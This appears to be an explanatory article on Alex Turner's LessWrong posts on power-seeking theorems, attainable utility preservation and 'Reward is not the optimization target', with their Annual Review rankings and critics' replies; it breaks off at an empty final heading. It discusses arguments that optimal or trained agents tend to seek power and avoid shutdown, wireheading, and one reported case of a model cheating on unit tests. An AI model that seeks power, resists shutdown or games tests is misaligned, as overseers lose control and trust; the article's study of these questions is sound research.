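# Alex Turner's posts on power-seeking and shard theory in the LessWrong Annual Reviews

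## How the Annual Review works and where Turner's posts placed

Alex Turner is a researcher in AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to pursue what people want. He publishes much of his work as TurnTrout on LessWrong, a community blog about human rationality where AI has become a leading subject. His theorems and essays on power-seeking explain why agents with very different goals might all try to gain control over their surroundings, and in his work on impact measures he looks for ways to penalise an agent for side effects. In 2022 he argued that a trained system does not necessarily pursue the reward used to train it. He and Quintin Pope developed that argument into shard theory, an account of how training forms values.

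Turner's posts on both power-seeking and shard theory have been considered in LessWrong's Annual Review, in which users nominate, review and vote on posts at least a year old. Each Review is named after the year its posts were published, so the "2022 Review" began in December 2023. *2019 Review*, the organisers' announcement of that year's results, gives two main aims besides producing a book: to create common knowledge about what users think of particular posts, and to improve the long-term incentives for authors.

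### Reinforcement learning in brief

Several of Turner's titles use terms from reinforcement learning (RL), a way of training a system by scoring its behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward function is the rule that assigns the scores, and the policy is the rule the system uses to choose an action in each situation. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training changes the numbers inside it. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of the environment. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that a given action leads to a given next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

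A cleaning robot might work in a flat with a charging dock, a hall and a kitchen, in a row. At each step, the robot either stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring place. Those three places and the moves between them make up the MDP. The reward function could give 1 point for every step the robot spends in the kitchen and nothing elsewhere. "Head for the kitchen and stay there" is one policy, and "never move" is another.

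Researchers usually discount later rewards, multiplying them by a fixed factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a robot that starts in the hall and heads for the kitchen collects 0, then 0.9, then 0.81, and so on, for a total of 9. A robot that never leaves the hall collects 0. No policy collects more than 9 from the hall, so heading for the kitchen is optimal.

If the reward function rewards time in the dock instead, the optimal policy sends the robot the other way, even though the flat is unchanged. Turner's power-seeking theorems describe what optimal policies have in common when the reward function varies and the environment stays fixed. His later posts on reward are about what a real policy ends up pursuing after training has adjusted it.

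### From nomination to final vote

*The 2023 LessWrong Review*, the organisers' announcement for posts from 2023, describes three phases. Users first vote on which posts deserve a closer look, and posts with two positive votes advance. For the next four weeks, anyone may write reviews and debate the posts. Posts with at least one written review then go to a two-week final vote, which decides the ranking. Anyone whose account predated 2023 could vote in that review.

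The review requirement removes many posts. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, users nominated 579 of the 5,330 posts from that year. Of those, 363 had the two votes they needed to go forward, but only 168 received a review. The rule was looser in the first Review, which covered posts from 2018, and most but not all posts on that ballot had a review. Authors may review their own posts. Turner reviewed his own *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, and in *2019 Review Rewrite* he announced that he had also rewritten the whole post for the Review.

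In the final vote, each user has a budget of points, 500 in both the 2018 and 2022 Reviews, to spend on positive or negative votes of varying strength. In the 2023 Review, a vote of strength n used n(n+1)/2 points, so a 1 used 1 point, a 4 used 10 and a 9 used 45. At those rates, 500 points are enough for fifty votes of 4 or eleven votes of 9. In the 2022 results, a 1 is labelled "good", a 4 "important" and a 9 "extremely important".

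The 2018 vote seems to have used the same point schedule. A comment under *2018 Review*, the announcement of the first results, mentions a user who spent 465 points to give a single post −30, which is exactly 30 × 31 / 2. If points had been the square of a vote's strength, that vote would have taken 900, far over the 500-point budget. Another commenter on the same page did assume squaring, and gave the example of a voter who uses up 500 points on five votes of strength 10, at 100 points each. Under the schedule that fits the 465-point vote, those five votes would take 275 points in total.

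How much a user's vote counts has always depended on their karma, the score users earn when others upvote their posts and comments. Only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote in the first Review, according to an organiser's comment under *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*. Later Reviews let newer users vote but gave the established group's votes more weight, eventually three times as much. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* describes a finer scale that multiplies most long-standing users' votes by about eight or nine, and a few users' votes by up to fourteen. In the 2022 Review, the most important one for Turner, 121 of the 333 voters had at least 1,000 karma. They cast 2,801 of the 5,007 votes before any extra weighting, so his placings that year mainly reflect the judgement of LessWrong's regulars.

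### Where the posts placed

The published lists for 2021, 2022 and 2023 are numbered from 0, so the places below for those years are one higher than the listed numbers.

| Review | Post | Place | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (75 posts) | None among the leading posts | Not established | |
| 2019 (116 posts) | *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* | Below 15th; in the book | Logan Smith |
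| 2019 | *Reframing Impact* | Below 15th; in the book | None |
| 2020 (121 posts) | Not established | Not established | |
| 2021 (149 posts) | *Lessons I've Learned from Self-Teaching* | 69th | None |
| 2022 (168 posts) | *Reward is not the optimization target* | 5th | None |
| 2022 | *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* | 13th | None |
| 2022 | *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment* | 44th | Quintin Pope |
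| 2022 | *The shard theory of human values* | 49th | Quintin Pope |
| 2022 | *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* | 146th | None |
| 2023 (214 posts on the list) | *Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector* | 18th | Several |
| 2023 | *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"* | 153rd | None |
| 2024 (196 posts on the list) | A post on gradient routing | Top 50; exact place not established | Several |

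*2018 Review* names the top posts overall and the top posts about AI, and none of them is Turner's. It names only nine of the twenty AI posts on the ballot, so one of his could have placed lower. LessWrong's later selection of the best AI posts from 2018 doesn't include any of his either.

Both of Turner's 2019 posts probably finished somewhere between 16th and about 50th of 116, a range inferred from how the review team chose essays for print rather than from a published rank. *2019 Review* lists the top fifteen by the votes of users with 1,000 karma or more, and none are by Turner. *Book Launch* announces *The Engines of Cognition*, a four-volume set of 2019 essays, and its table of contents includes both of his posts. (It lists the power-seeking post in two different volumes, which a reader suspected was a typo.) An organiser later explained that the team had worked down the ranking until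 the books were full, skipping pieces that did not suit print, and put the cut at roughly the top 40 to 50. In May 2023 Turner added a note at the top of the power-seeking post calling it "practically irrelevant to alignment".

It is unclear which of Turner's posts, if any, were on the 2020 ballot. LessWrong's selected AI posts from 2020 include none of his, as was also the case for 2018.

Turner's reputation at the time rested on power-seeking theory, but his only post in *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* is about how to teach yourself technical subjects. His theory posts were not on the ballot, so voters never got to score them. Their absence doesn't show that voters rejected them, because a post can miss the ballot simply by lacking a reviewer. Voters were open to the topic, and ranked Nate Soares's commentary on another researcher's report about power-seeking AI 35th.

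Turner had five posts on the 2022 ballot, and two of them placed in the top fifteen. *Reward is not the optimization target* came fifth, behind four broad assessments of the danger from AI and what to do about it, so it was the highest-placed post with a specific claim about how training works. *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, another of the five and part of the same line of thought, came 146th of the 161 posts with a positive total. Among other people's posts on these themes, *Models Don't "Get Reward"* came 39th, and *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem*, a direct criticism, came 117th.

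Turner's highest-placed post in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* came 18th. It describes experimental work on changing what a language model writes by adding a vector to its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. His post on the word "agents", which continues his earlier complaints about how people talk about reinforcement learning, placed much lower. A dialogue about how Turner should handle his Google DeepMind equity came 198th, listed under the name of Oliver Habryka, who helps run the site. The table omits it because it concerns Turner's finances rather than his research.

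LessWrong's summaries of the posts selected in the 2024 Review include one on gradient routing, a method that Alex Cloud, Turner and colleagues introduced that year. Gradient routing controls which parts of a neural network learn from which data, so that researchers can later monitor or delete a part. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* puts the number of selected posts at 50, so the gradient routing post placed somewhere among those 50.

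### How far to trust a rank

The organisers acknowledged that the first vote was noisy. A typical post in 2018 received votes from 17 people, and a change of 10 to 15 points in its total could move it about ten places. Two or three people casting moderately strong votes, or one casting a very strong vote, could cause that change. *2018 Review* recommends treating a post's place as accurate to within about ten positions, but says the posts at the very top were very unlikely to have ended up much lower. For the first half of the voting period, the ballot mistakenly showed posts in a fixed order, and those near the top drew 15 to 30 per cent more voters. An error in the points formula also made negative votes use slightly too few points.

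Turnout has grown since: 59 voters for 2018, 88 for 2019, 211 for 2020, 238 for 2021, 333 for 2022, 408 for 2023 and 363 for 2024. The ballot grew as well, so the vote's reliability improved less than turnout alone suggests. The average post received about 17 votes for 2018, 19 for 2021 and 30 for 2022. From 2018 to 2022, turnout rose more than fivefold, while votes per post less than doubled. The ten-place margin from 2018 does not carry over exactly, since the weighting of votes changed too, but a margin of several places in the middle of the 2022 list seems a fair guess.

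A larger electorate doesn't help much if voters skip posts they can't assess, and technical alignment posts are the most likely to be skipped. In the comments on the *2019 Review* results, two people said they hadn't voted on many alignment posts, one because they felt unable to evaluate them and the other because doing it properly would have taken too much effort. A third replied that AI posts had received about as many nonzero votes as other posts, and that ranking by average vote gave almost the same order. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show how well the people who did vote understood the mathematics.

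The winner can also depend on who votes. In the 2020 Review, the full electorate put microCOVID, a tool for estimating the risk of catching Covid, far ahead of everything else. Users with 1,000 karma or more preferred a draft report on AI timelines, as did members of the Alignment Forum, a sister site for alignment researchers. Authors' names may also affect the results. Raemon (2024), in *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, recalled that the team deliberately hid authors' names in the first Review but mostly stopped doing so within a few years. Turner's name was familiar on the site by 2022, but nobody has measured whether that helped him.

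The gap between Turner's 5th and 146th places in 2022 is meaningful, but the gap between 44th and 49th is not. Placing 49th still mattered for *The shard theory of human values*, because LessWrong permanently showcases the top 50 posts of each year.

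## The power-seeking and impact-measure posts

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro conjectured that advanced AI systems might seek power whatever their goals, because power helps with almost any goal. Alignment researchers call this instrumental convergence. For example, a system built to make paperclips and one built to make people look happy would both benefit from more computers, and neither could pursue its goal after being shut down. An earlier formal treatment assumed that an agent's goals depend on "resources". Turner dropped that assumption and tried to show when power is useful for most goals, using only states, actions and rewards.

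### POWER and the waiting game

*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* explains the theory with a small game. An agent can eat candy, eat chocolate or hug a friend, and its choice is permanent. Each outcome has a random reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and an optimal agent picks the outcome with the highest reward. Three random numbers divide the interval from 0 to 1 into four pieces of equal average length, so the highest reward is 3/4 on average. With two outcomes the average is 2/3, and with only one it is 1/2.

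Turner writes POWER in capitals to separate his measure from the everyday word. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define it for a state s and a discount rate γ (0.9 in the cleaning robot's case):

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V(s, γ) is the maximum discounted reward an agent can collect starting from s. The average is over all the reward functions under consideration. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in that state and can't change that. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, because the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1. At the start of the candy game, POWER is 3/4.

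Turner then changes the game so that the agent can either take the candy at once or wait, and only waiting leads to the chocolate and the hug. Waiting leaves two outcomes open and has a POWER of 2/3, while taking the candy leaves one and has a POWER of 1/2. In Turner's terms, waiting "seeks POWER" compared with taking the candy.

How often waiting is optimal depends on the discount rate γ. When γ is close to 0, only the next step matters, so the agent compares the reward for candy with the reward for the waiting state itself, and waiting is optimal for half of all reward functions. When γ is close to 1, the final outcome matters far more than anything on the way. Each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be the best, and two of them are reached through the waiting state, so waiting is optimal for 2/3 of reward functions.

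The same reasoning applies to shutdown. One of Turner's examples has eleven states where an agent could settle, one of which represents being switched off. A sufficiently far-sighted agent chooses shutdown only if that state has the highest reward of the eleven, which is true for 1 in 11 reward functions. Adding more states lowers that fraction.

A commenter compared POWER to a player's average performance in a tournament, and the share of reward functions for which a move is optimal to the player's number of first places. Players with good averages usually win more often, but not always, and the first version of the post got this point wrong.

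### The error and the rewrite

The post, originally titled "Seeking Power is Provably Instrumentally Convergent in MDPs", claimed without qualification that optimal policies tend to seek power. Alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah noticed that Turner had misinterpreted one of his own results. He amended the post and explained the problem in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*. In his example, a student can go to college, which leads to either of two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third career and still allows college afterwards. Trade school gives the student more power because it keeps all three careers open. But if each career is equally likely to be the best one, two thirds of students should go straight to college, because trade school would only delay them.

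Turner considered whether the general claim might still be true for some other reason and concluded that it was not. His counterexample doesn't depend on his definition of power. In it, an agent can go up to a state it can never leave, or go right along a path that ends in a choice between two final states. On any sensible view, going right leaves more options. Turner makes high rewards more common than low ones (the chance that a reward is below x is x²) and sets the discount rate at 0.12. He reports that going up is then optimal about 91% of the time.

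That figure can't be right, because Turner's own formula gives about 51%. The value of going right is a weighted average of rewards, with a weight of 0.88 on the first state, about 0.11 on the second and about 0.01 on the better final state. This average has a mean of at least 2/3. The chance that the reward for going up beats any given value v is 1 − v², so the chance that going up is optimal can't exceed 1 − (2/3)², or 5/9. The counterexample still holds, since the move with fewer options is optimal slightly more often than not. Averaging several rewards evens them out, so going right produces very high values less often than a single reward does. But the effect is tiny, and the example gives no reason to think that large exceptions are common.

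By the time of his self-review for the 2019 Review, Turner had spent several hundred hours extending the theorems and rewriting the paper, with three and a half pages of appendix on what "power-seeking" means. He was still excited about the work. The new version of the post replaced the blanket claim with conditions under which it holds. If two actions lead to separate sets of final states, one set is larger in a precise sense, and γ is close enough to 1, then the action leading to the larger set seeks POWER and is optimal for more reward functions.

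Turner illustrates this with a version of tic-tac-toe that gives each final board a random reward instead of rewarding wins. In one position, five of the six moves end the game immediately, and the sixth leads to a choice of five other endings. The sixth move is optimal for half of all reward functions, and each of the other moves is optimal for a tenth.

He also changed his terminology. Andrew Critch, a co-author of the paper, had asked about the term "instrumental convergence": "what, exactly, is doing the converging?" Optimal policies don't approach anything over time. Turner proposed "robustly instrumental" for actions that help with many different goals, and put the phrase in the post's title. Few people adopted it, and by 2022 he had gone back to "convergently instrumental".

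At the time, Turner also argued in his *review of debate on instrumental convergence* that a well-known 2019 exchange among prominent AI researchers did not belong in the Annual Review, partly because it lacked formal grounding. He wrote that his own formalisms provided "great abstractions" for thinking about the subject.

### Wentworth's objection

The most detailed outside review came from John Wentworth, another alignment researcher. He thought the post's notion of power was basically correct and called the post excellent on that basis alone. His complaint was about MDPs, where a state describes the entire world as a single block. If a robot moves a cup, the world goes from one state to another, and nothing in the model records that everything except the cup stayed the same. This makes it hard to describe resources, two agents competing for the same thing, or an agent that controls only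 part of the world.

Wentworth's own explanation of instrumental convergence starts with those parts. In a real-time strategy game, players can build, destroy and move many units, but resource counts matter most over a long match because replacing anything uses up resources. Players with different long-term plans therefore fight over the same few resources. Wentworth suggested that the real world is similar, in that only a handful of the things an agent can affect nearby have much influence on anything far away. He wanted to model this with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables and their dependencies, in which the agent's decisions set some of the variables. He expected the results to agree with POWER and also to explain where power comes from.

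Wentworth also had the more ambitious aim of removing an assumption from coherence theorems. These theorems show that an agent that doesn't waste resources behaves as if it were maximising some utility function, but they usually have to assume a resource, such as money, that the agent can always use more of. Wentworth hoped that the few variables with distant influence could serve as that resource.

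Turner replied that Wentworth was right, and compared his own theorems to the Sylow theorems in group theory. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining them, and the Sylow theorems let mathematicians deduce facts about a group's internal structure from its size alone. For instance, any group with 15 elements contains exactly one subgroup of size 3 and exactly one of size 5. The Sylow theorems are valuable even when a mathematician doesn't know a group's size. Turner argued that his theorems likewise let people draw conclusions about power from summary facts about an environment, even though people rarely have those facts for the real world. He agreed that a theory of which features of the world create power was still needed. He also pointed out that an agent whose utility is the same whatever happens has no reason to control anything, so Wentworth's principle should describe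 what an agent cares about controlling "if it cares at all".

The Sylow comparison is a good defence of the mathematics, but making it means accepting Wentworth's practical point. Turner himself said that nobody could calculate POWER for a nontrivial environment. Anyone applying the theorems to a real AI system has to argue informally about which actions leave more options open, and that argument needs something like Wentworth's resource counts.

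### Readers who doubted the theorems

One reviewer praised the post for making instrumental convergence rigorous enough to face tougher scrutiny from outside the field. A reader answered that they understood instrumental convergence, a very simple idea, very well but couldn't follow the paper after hours of work. They worried that this made it a poor choice for persuading outsiders. Turner replied that most readers had understood the important parts and that he had already rewritten the paper extensively. Two reviewers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had been very positive. A third had been very negative and had found real shortcomings, which Turner said he had fixed.

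The theorems were becoming more general. The early results assumed, unrealistically, that every state's reward comes independently from the same distribution. Turner and colleagues later replaced this assumption with an argument from symmetry. If a reward function makes the move with fewer options optimal, some way of shuffling its rewards among the states makes the move with more options optimal. When the environment has the right symmetry, at least as many shuffled versions of any reward function favour keeping options open as favour closing them.

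In 2021 a commenter who had probably spent more than 40 hours on the paper objected that this was still too obscure. They counted about 19 nontrivial definitions and found no simple description of the environments to which the main result applied. They argued that nobody should cite the paper as formal proof of a core argument about AI risk. Their best example was a version of Pac-Man with a randomly moving ghost. A player who dies at once is certain to end up on one particular "game over" screen, but a player who survives can't guarantee any particular final screen, because the ghost could be anywhere. The theorem doesn't apply here because it requires the options after one move to match part of the options after the other exactly.

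Turner agreed that the paper should explain its conditions better, but thought he had hedged its claims enough. He could apply the theory to almost every environment he thought of, and took this as evidence that its scope was wide enough to be interesting. The Pac-Man objection still seems correct, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can make the matching condition hard to satisfy. Randomness doesn't make survival any less useful to the player. But most real environments are at least as unpredictable as a randomly moving ghost, so the exact theorem covers fewer of them than its Pac-Man illustration suggests.

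Another commenter questioned the framing. Turner had shown that keeping options open tends to be optimal, called this power-seeking and drawn an alarming conclusion. He could equally have said that optimal agents avoid irreversible changes, and the commenter thought many of the same readers would then have felt reassured. Two people with opposing views on alignment might each take the theorems alone as support for their own view.

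Turner answered with a branching tree in which rewards lie only at the tips. At each fork, the branch with more tips is better for most goals, but every agent still ends up at a single tip with no options left. Agents keep their options open to use them later, much as people earn money to spend it, so the theorems don't imply that an agent will avoid irreversible acts. He agreed that readers shouldn't update too much on the results, but his reason was that by then he thought the focus on optimal policies was a mistake.

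### Reframing Impact and attainable utility preservation

The power-seeking post is part of *Reframing Impact*, a sequence about how to stop an AI system from causing damage that its designers forgot to forbid. Turner starts from the idea that people feel an event has affected them when it changes their ability to get what they want, which he calls their attainable utility. Losing a job has a large impact in this sense, while a pebble moving on a distant beach has almost none.

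Attainable utility preservation (AUP) applies the idea to an AI agent. The designer chooses some goals besides the agent's main task. Before each action, the agent compares how well it could pursue those goals after acting with how well it could pursue them after doing nothing, and it loses reward for any difference. Suppose the shortest route across a room takes a robot through a vase. Breaking the vase rules out every goal that needs it intact, so if the chosen goals include one of those, the robot has a reason to go round. The designer doesn't have to list everything the robot should leave alone.

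Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture connects AUP to power. He proposed that goals that conflict with human values tend to produce catastrophes because they give an agent reasons to seek power. If he is right, an agent that pursues its task without gaining power should be much safer, even with a flawed goal.

For the 2019 Review, a LessWrong user turned the predictions in the sequence's concluding post into questions that anyone could answer. Bird Concept, in *Bird Concept's 2019 Reviews*, collected these probabilities:

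| Claim | Turner | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility describes how people feel impacted | 95% | 75%, 80%, 80% |
| An idealised AUP prevents catastrophe, if the conjecture is true | 85% | 67% |
| Powerful RL on arbitrary rewards generally produces agents that try to take over the world | 75% | 90%, 95% |
| The catastrophic convergence conjecture is true | 70% | 59%, 65%, 65%, 75% |
| Some version of AUP solves side effects for subhuman agents on a very wide range of real tasks | 65% | 72% |
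| For superhuman agents, it is better to penalise gains in the agent's own attainable utility than in others' | 65% | 55% |

The table has too few answers to show much about what LessWrong as a whole believed, and is more useful as a record of Turner's views. His 75% estimate for attempted takeovers is about trained agents, whereas his theorems were about optimal policies. That difference later became his main reason for disowning the power-seeking post.

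### The 2023 edit

Turner added a warning to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* on 16 May 2023. In it he dismissed the post's relevance to alignment but called it "beautiful" and "correct in its narrow technical claims". He objected to its "cripplingly unrealistic" picture of what reward functions do, and expected the post to harm readers' intuitions unless they had already absorbed his 2022 argument that trained systems need not pursue reward.

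The edit withdrew no theorem, and the rewritten post had already warned that learned policies are rarely optimal and that the results didn't prove that a superintelligent agent would seek power. But Turner had changed his mind about how much that limitation mattered. He and his colleagues had written that they expected their key conclusions to generalise beyond optimal policies. In the 2023 warning, he dropped that expectation for any argument that treats the reward function as the agent's goal.

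The warning did recommend a follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), as more realistic. In it, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli replace optimal agents with any decision-making process that people can redirect by changing its settings. In the waiting game, suppose some settings of a training process produce an agent that takes the candy. If similar changes to each of those settings would produce an agent that goes for the chocolate, or one that goes for the hug, then each has two counterparts that lead to waiting. The agent doesn't have to be optimal or even pursue reward. Turner and Tadepalli apply this reasoning to learned behaviour in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and warn that such training may eventually produce real agents that seek power.

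Turner therefore still thought that training could produce power-seeking agents. The follow-up removes the assumption of optimality but still relies on counting possible training settings, which developers don't choose at random. If they mostly choose settings that produce cooperative systems, it matters little that most possible settings would not. Turner and colleagues had already noted this problem for reward functions, since designers usually try to specify good ones.

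In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, David Thorstad goes further than Turner's own warning. He examines whether power-seeking theorems support the claim that AI may soon pose an existential risk, and argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. He discusses the 2022 follow-up as well as the original results, so his criticism isn't limited to Turner's work on optimal policies.

Thorstad also cites a 2023 paper by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár that tries to make the theorems relevant to trained agents. They assume that training gives an agent some goal consistent with the rewards it received, and show that under simplifying assumptions such an agent will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Considering only the goals that training could plausibly produce is an improvement on counting every possible reward function. But the argument still assumes that the trained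 system has such a goal, so only readers who reject Turner's later view of reward will find it persuasive.

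## Reward is not the optimization target

Turner set out his later view of reward in *Reward is not the optimization target*, a July 2022 post that came fifth in the 2022 Review. He thought it unlikely that a sufficiently capable RL system would seek reward for its own sake. Many people expected this, and Turner thought the word "reward" had misled them. A system that did seek reward for its own sake might take over whatever mechanism hands out its reward and keep it running forever, a failure that alignment researchers call wireheading.

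Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. In his main example, you go out for pizza with friends after work, and the first bite releases reward in your brain. Your brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby. Those thoughts are about shops and friends, so you become more likely to go out for pizza but no more interested in reward. If you had bought the pizza because you thought about how rewarding it would be, the same process would strengthen that thought and push you towards being a reward optimizer. Turner accepts that this can happen, but doesn't think it is the default.

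Turner concludes that a trained agent probably won't value reward above everything else. He also concludes that designers shouldn't read a reward function as a statement of how good each outcome is, because the role of reward in training is to change the network. In his phrase, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent".

### A single policy-gradient update

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy directly so that rewarded actions become more likely. Suppose a policy keeps a score, or logit, for each of two actions. It converts the scores z₁ and z₂ into probabilities, and the first action's probability is

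p₁ = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂)

Both scores start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. The agent happens to take the first action and gets a reward of 1. REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992, then changes each score by

learning rate × reward × slope of log p₁ with respect to that score

The slope is 1 − p₁ = 0.5 for the first score and −p₂ = −0.5 for the second. With a learning rate of 1, the scores move to 0.5 and −0.5, and the first action's probability rises to about 0.73. If the agent takes the same action again and receives the same reward, the probability rises to about 0.82.

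Reward enters this calculation only as a number that scales the step. A reward of 2 would double the first change in the scores, and a reward of 0 would leave the scores unchanged. The training code needs that number, but the step doesn't require the agent to represent, predict or even observe reward.

In a real system, the scores come from a large neural network, and the update adjusts the weights that produced them. A robot might have picked the first action because it detected rubbish near a bin, or because it predicted that its trainer would press a reward button. The update can strengthen either computation. The example refutes the idea that RL by definition produces reward optimizers, but an agent could still learn to want reward.

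Turner gave several reasons to expect that a trained agent usually won't seek reward for its own sake. He imagines a robot that learned to put rubbish away because a person pressed a reward button whenever it succeeded. Later the robot works out what the button does. Training has strengthened its rubbish-related computations, so it has no motive to press the button. It even has a motive not to, since a robot that came to care about the button would stop putting rubbish away. An agent with almost any other goal would have the same reason to avoid wireheading. Here Turner uses instrumental convergence, the idea behind his power-seeking work, as grounds for reassurance.

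He also answers the argument that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for passing on genes but didn't produce creatures whose main aim is to do so. The theorems that guarantee an optimal policy rely on thorough exploration, and a real agent that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

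In the original version, Turner wrote that agents which don't think about reward before getting it "will not become reward optimizers". In November 2022 he conceded that reward doesn't always reinforce the computations that came before it, even in policy-gradient methods. He replaced his original claim with a weaker one, that the most direct route to reward optimisation starts with an agent that already makes decisions for the sake of reward.

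### Christiano's and Ngo's objections

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the technique of training AI systems on human feedback, agreed in the comments that optimisation probably doesn't fully describe learned policies. But he pointed out that developers use gradient descent to find policies that get a lot of reward. In a system that understands the world well, "choose the actions I expect to lead to reward" will tend to outperform "try to complete the task", so he expected training to favour it over time. He argued that limited exploration could lead an agent to learn the task instead only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice. He also thought humans were weak evidence for Turner's view, because human brains do much more than search for rewarded behaviour. People don't seem to learn fear of death, for instance, from reward alone.

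Turner replied that Christiano's description fitted some algorithms and not others, and that many complications keep training from reaching the policy with the most reward. He expected policies in early and middle training to be collections of heuristics that are active in different contexts. Another commenter suggested that such an agent may come to want the task if reward and task go together in its first examples, and that by the time they diverge, it may understand its situation well enough to protect that goal.

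Christiano's objection is the hardest for Turner to answer because it doesn't depend on confusion about what reward is. Turner's red-object argument assumes that reward and the goal always coincide during training. When a grader makes mistakes, an agent that anticipates them scores higher than one that does the job properly, so training can select for the first.

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, recognised the idea from his own earlier report, *AGI safety from first principles*. He told Turner that "you've stated it far too strongly", and that fewer people were making the mistake than Turner believed, including in mainstream RL. He particularly disliked Turner's advice to treat any reasoning based on reward optimisation as suspect. Ngo said Turner should check whether that work was meant in a way compatible with his point before dismissing it.

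Turner answered that he had considered whether most alignment researchers already understood the point, and had concluded from statements they kept making that they didn't. He thought few people had really absorbed it, even among those who called it obvious. He admitted that the post was vague about who was wrong, and said he had worried about making people defensive.

Two commenters who had co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper about trained systems whose goals differ from their training objective, said that their paper already contained the central idea. Another commenter said the post's title conflated the target of the training algorithm with the target of the policy it produces. That distinction weakens Turner's appendix, which quotes RL texts that describe agents as maximising reward. Most of the quoted sentences are true of the algorithm's purpose, so they don't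 show that the writers were wrong about trained policies. Turner himself is better evidence that RL researchers made this mistake, since he had written a PhD on RL theory and still believed the claim he was now attacking.

### What the Review's reviewers said

The most detailed review is by LessWrong user Olli Järviniemi, who ranked the post "among the top posts of the year". He said it finally helped him understand the inner alignment problem, which is how to get a trained system to pursue the intended objective. After reading *Risks from Learned Optimization*, he could repeat the terms but did not understand them. He also thought the post corrected people who assume that agents maximise reward by definition, and that it encouraged a habit of asking how each update changes a system's thinking, instead of reasoning only about the highest-scoring policy.

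Järviniemi found the post meandering and wondered why Turner didn't just state his point directly, but admitted that he couldn't say it better himself. Turner called the review very thoughtful and specifically agreed that the post meandered. In his self-review, Turner called the post his most important of 2022, but wished he had put its lessons more plainly and used less in-group terminology.

Järviniemi later retracted his review because, he said, he felt unsure about the details of RL algorithms and deferred to people who disagreed with Turner. He then reinstated it. On reflection, he still thought the basic points were true, but he added that they are compatible with reward-seeking behaviour, which he considered very likely. His example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that cheated on the unit tests developers use to check code.

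Turner's self-review also bears on Ngo's doubt about how common the mistake was. He reported that at an alignment workshop Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, had presented reward maximisation as what RL produces, and had been incredulous when Turner disagreed. A commenter suspected that Bengio had been talking about the training process and Turner about the trained policy. Turner was fairly sure that Bengio had meant trained policies, though he said Bengio later seemed to back down. The exchange suggests that at least one eminent researcher held the view Turner was criticising, but it doesn't show how widespread that view was.

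Both of these reviews are favourable, and the sharpest criticism came from arguments elsewhere on the site.

### The 2023 scope note and AlphaZero

On 18 September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the post to "the model-free policy gradient setting" and named REINFORCE and PPO as examples. PPO is a later refinement of REINFORCE that developers have often used to train language models. Model-free methods improve a policy from experience without planning ahead, while model-based methods use a model of the environment to predict what different actions would lead to.

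Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argued that the limit excludes the systems that matter most, humans and advanced AI, because they plan. His main example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. AlphaZero's neural network estimates how good a position is, and a search procedure uses those estimates to explore possible continuations. Gwern pointed out that with enough search, the program reaches finished games, and the real results correct any errors in the estimates. Go programs of this kind will give up territory to make a narrow win safer, because the reward depends on winning, not the margin.

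Turner didn't accept the AlphaZero example. He agreed that an agent optimises reward if most of its skill comes from searching directly for reward. But he argued that much of AlphaZero's skill is in its learned estimates, which might track things that correlated with reward in the past. He also said that the note described what the post had analysed, but that he thought the post's lesson applied more widely.

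Each side is right about part of AlphaZero. If someone changed the rules so that losing earned the reward, a search deep enough to reach finished games would soon favour losing moves, while a shallow search would keep using the old estimates. In ordinary Go, though, winning is both the task and the source of reward. AlphaZero can't settle the dispute because Turner's definition distinguishes agents only when the two differ.

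Gwern's other argument is a stronger objection to the scope note, because it concerns model-free training. He made it in *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a LessWrong question thread started in October 2024. Suppose REINFORCE trains a simple network to choose between two levers, and only the left one gives reward. If the reward moves to the right lever after training stops, the network keeps choosing left. Now suppose REINFORCE trains a recurrent network, which has a memory, on a version where the reward sometimes switches levers and the network can see its past rewards. After a switch, it might try the old lever about five times, get no reward, and move to the other lever, with no further change to its weights.

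So a model-free method can produce a policy that follows reward wherever it goes. Gwern also accepted that model-based training can produce a policy that doesn't optimise reward. Getting reward is the whole task in his lever example, so the example doesn't show an agent abandoning a task for reward. But it does show that the type of training algorithm doesn't determine what the trained policy pursues.

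### Reward hacking and Turner's reply

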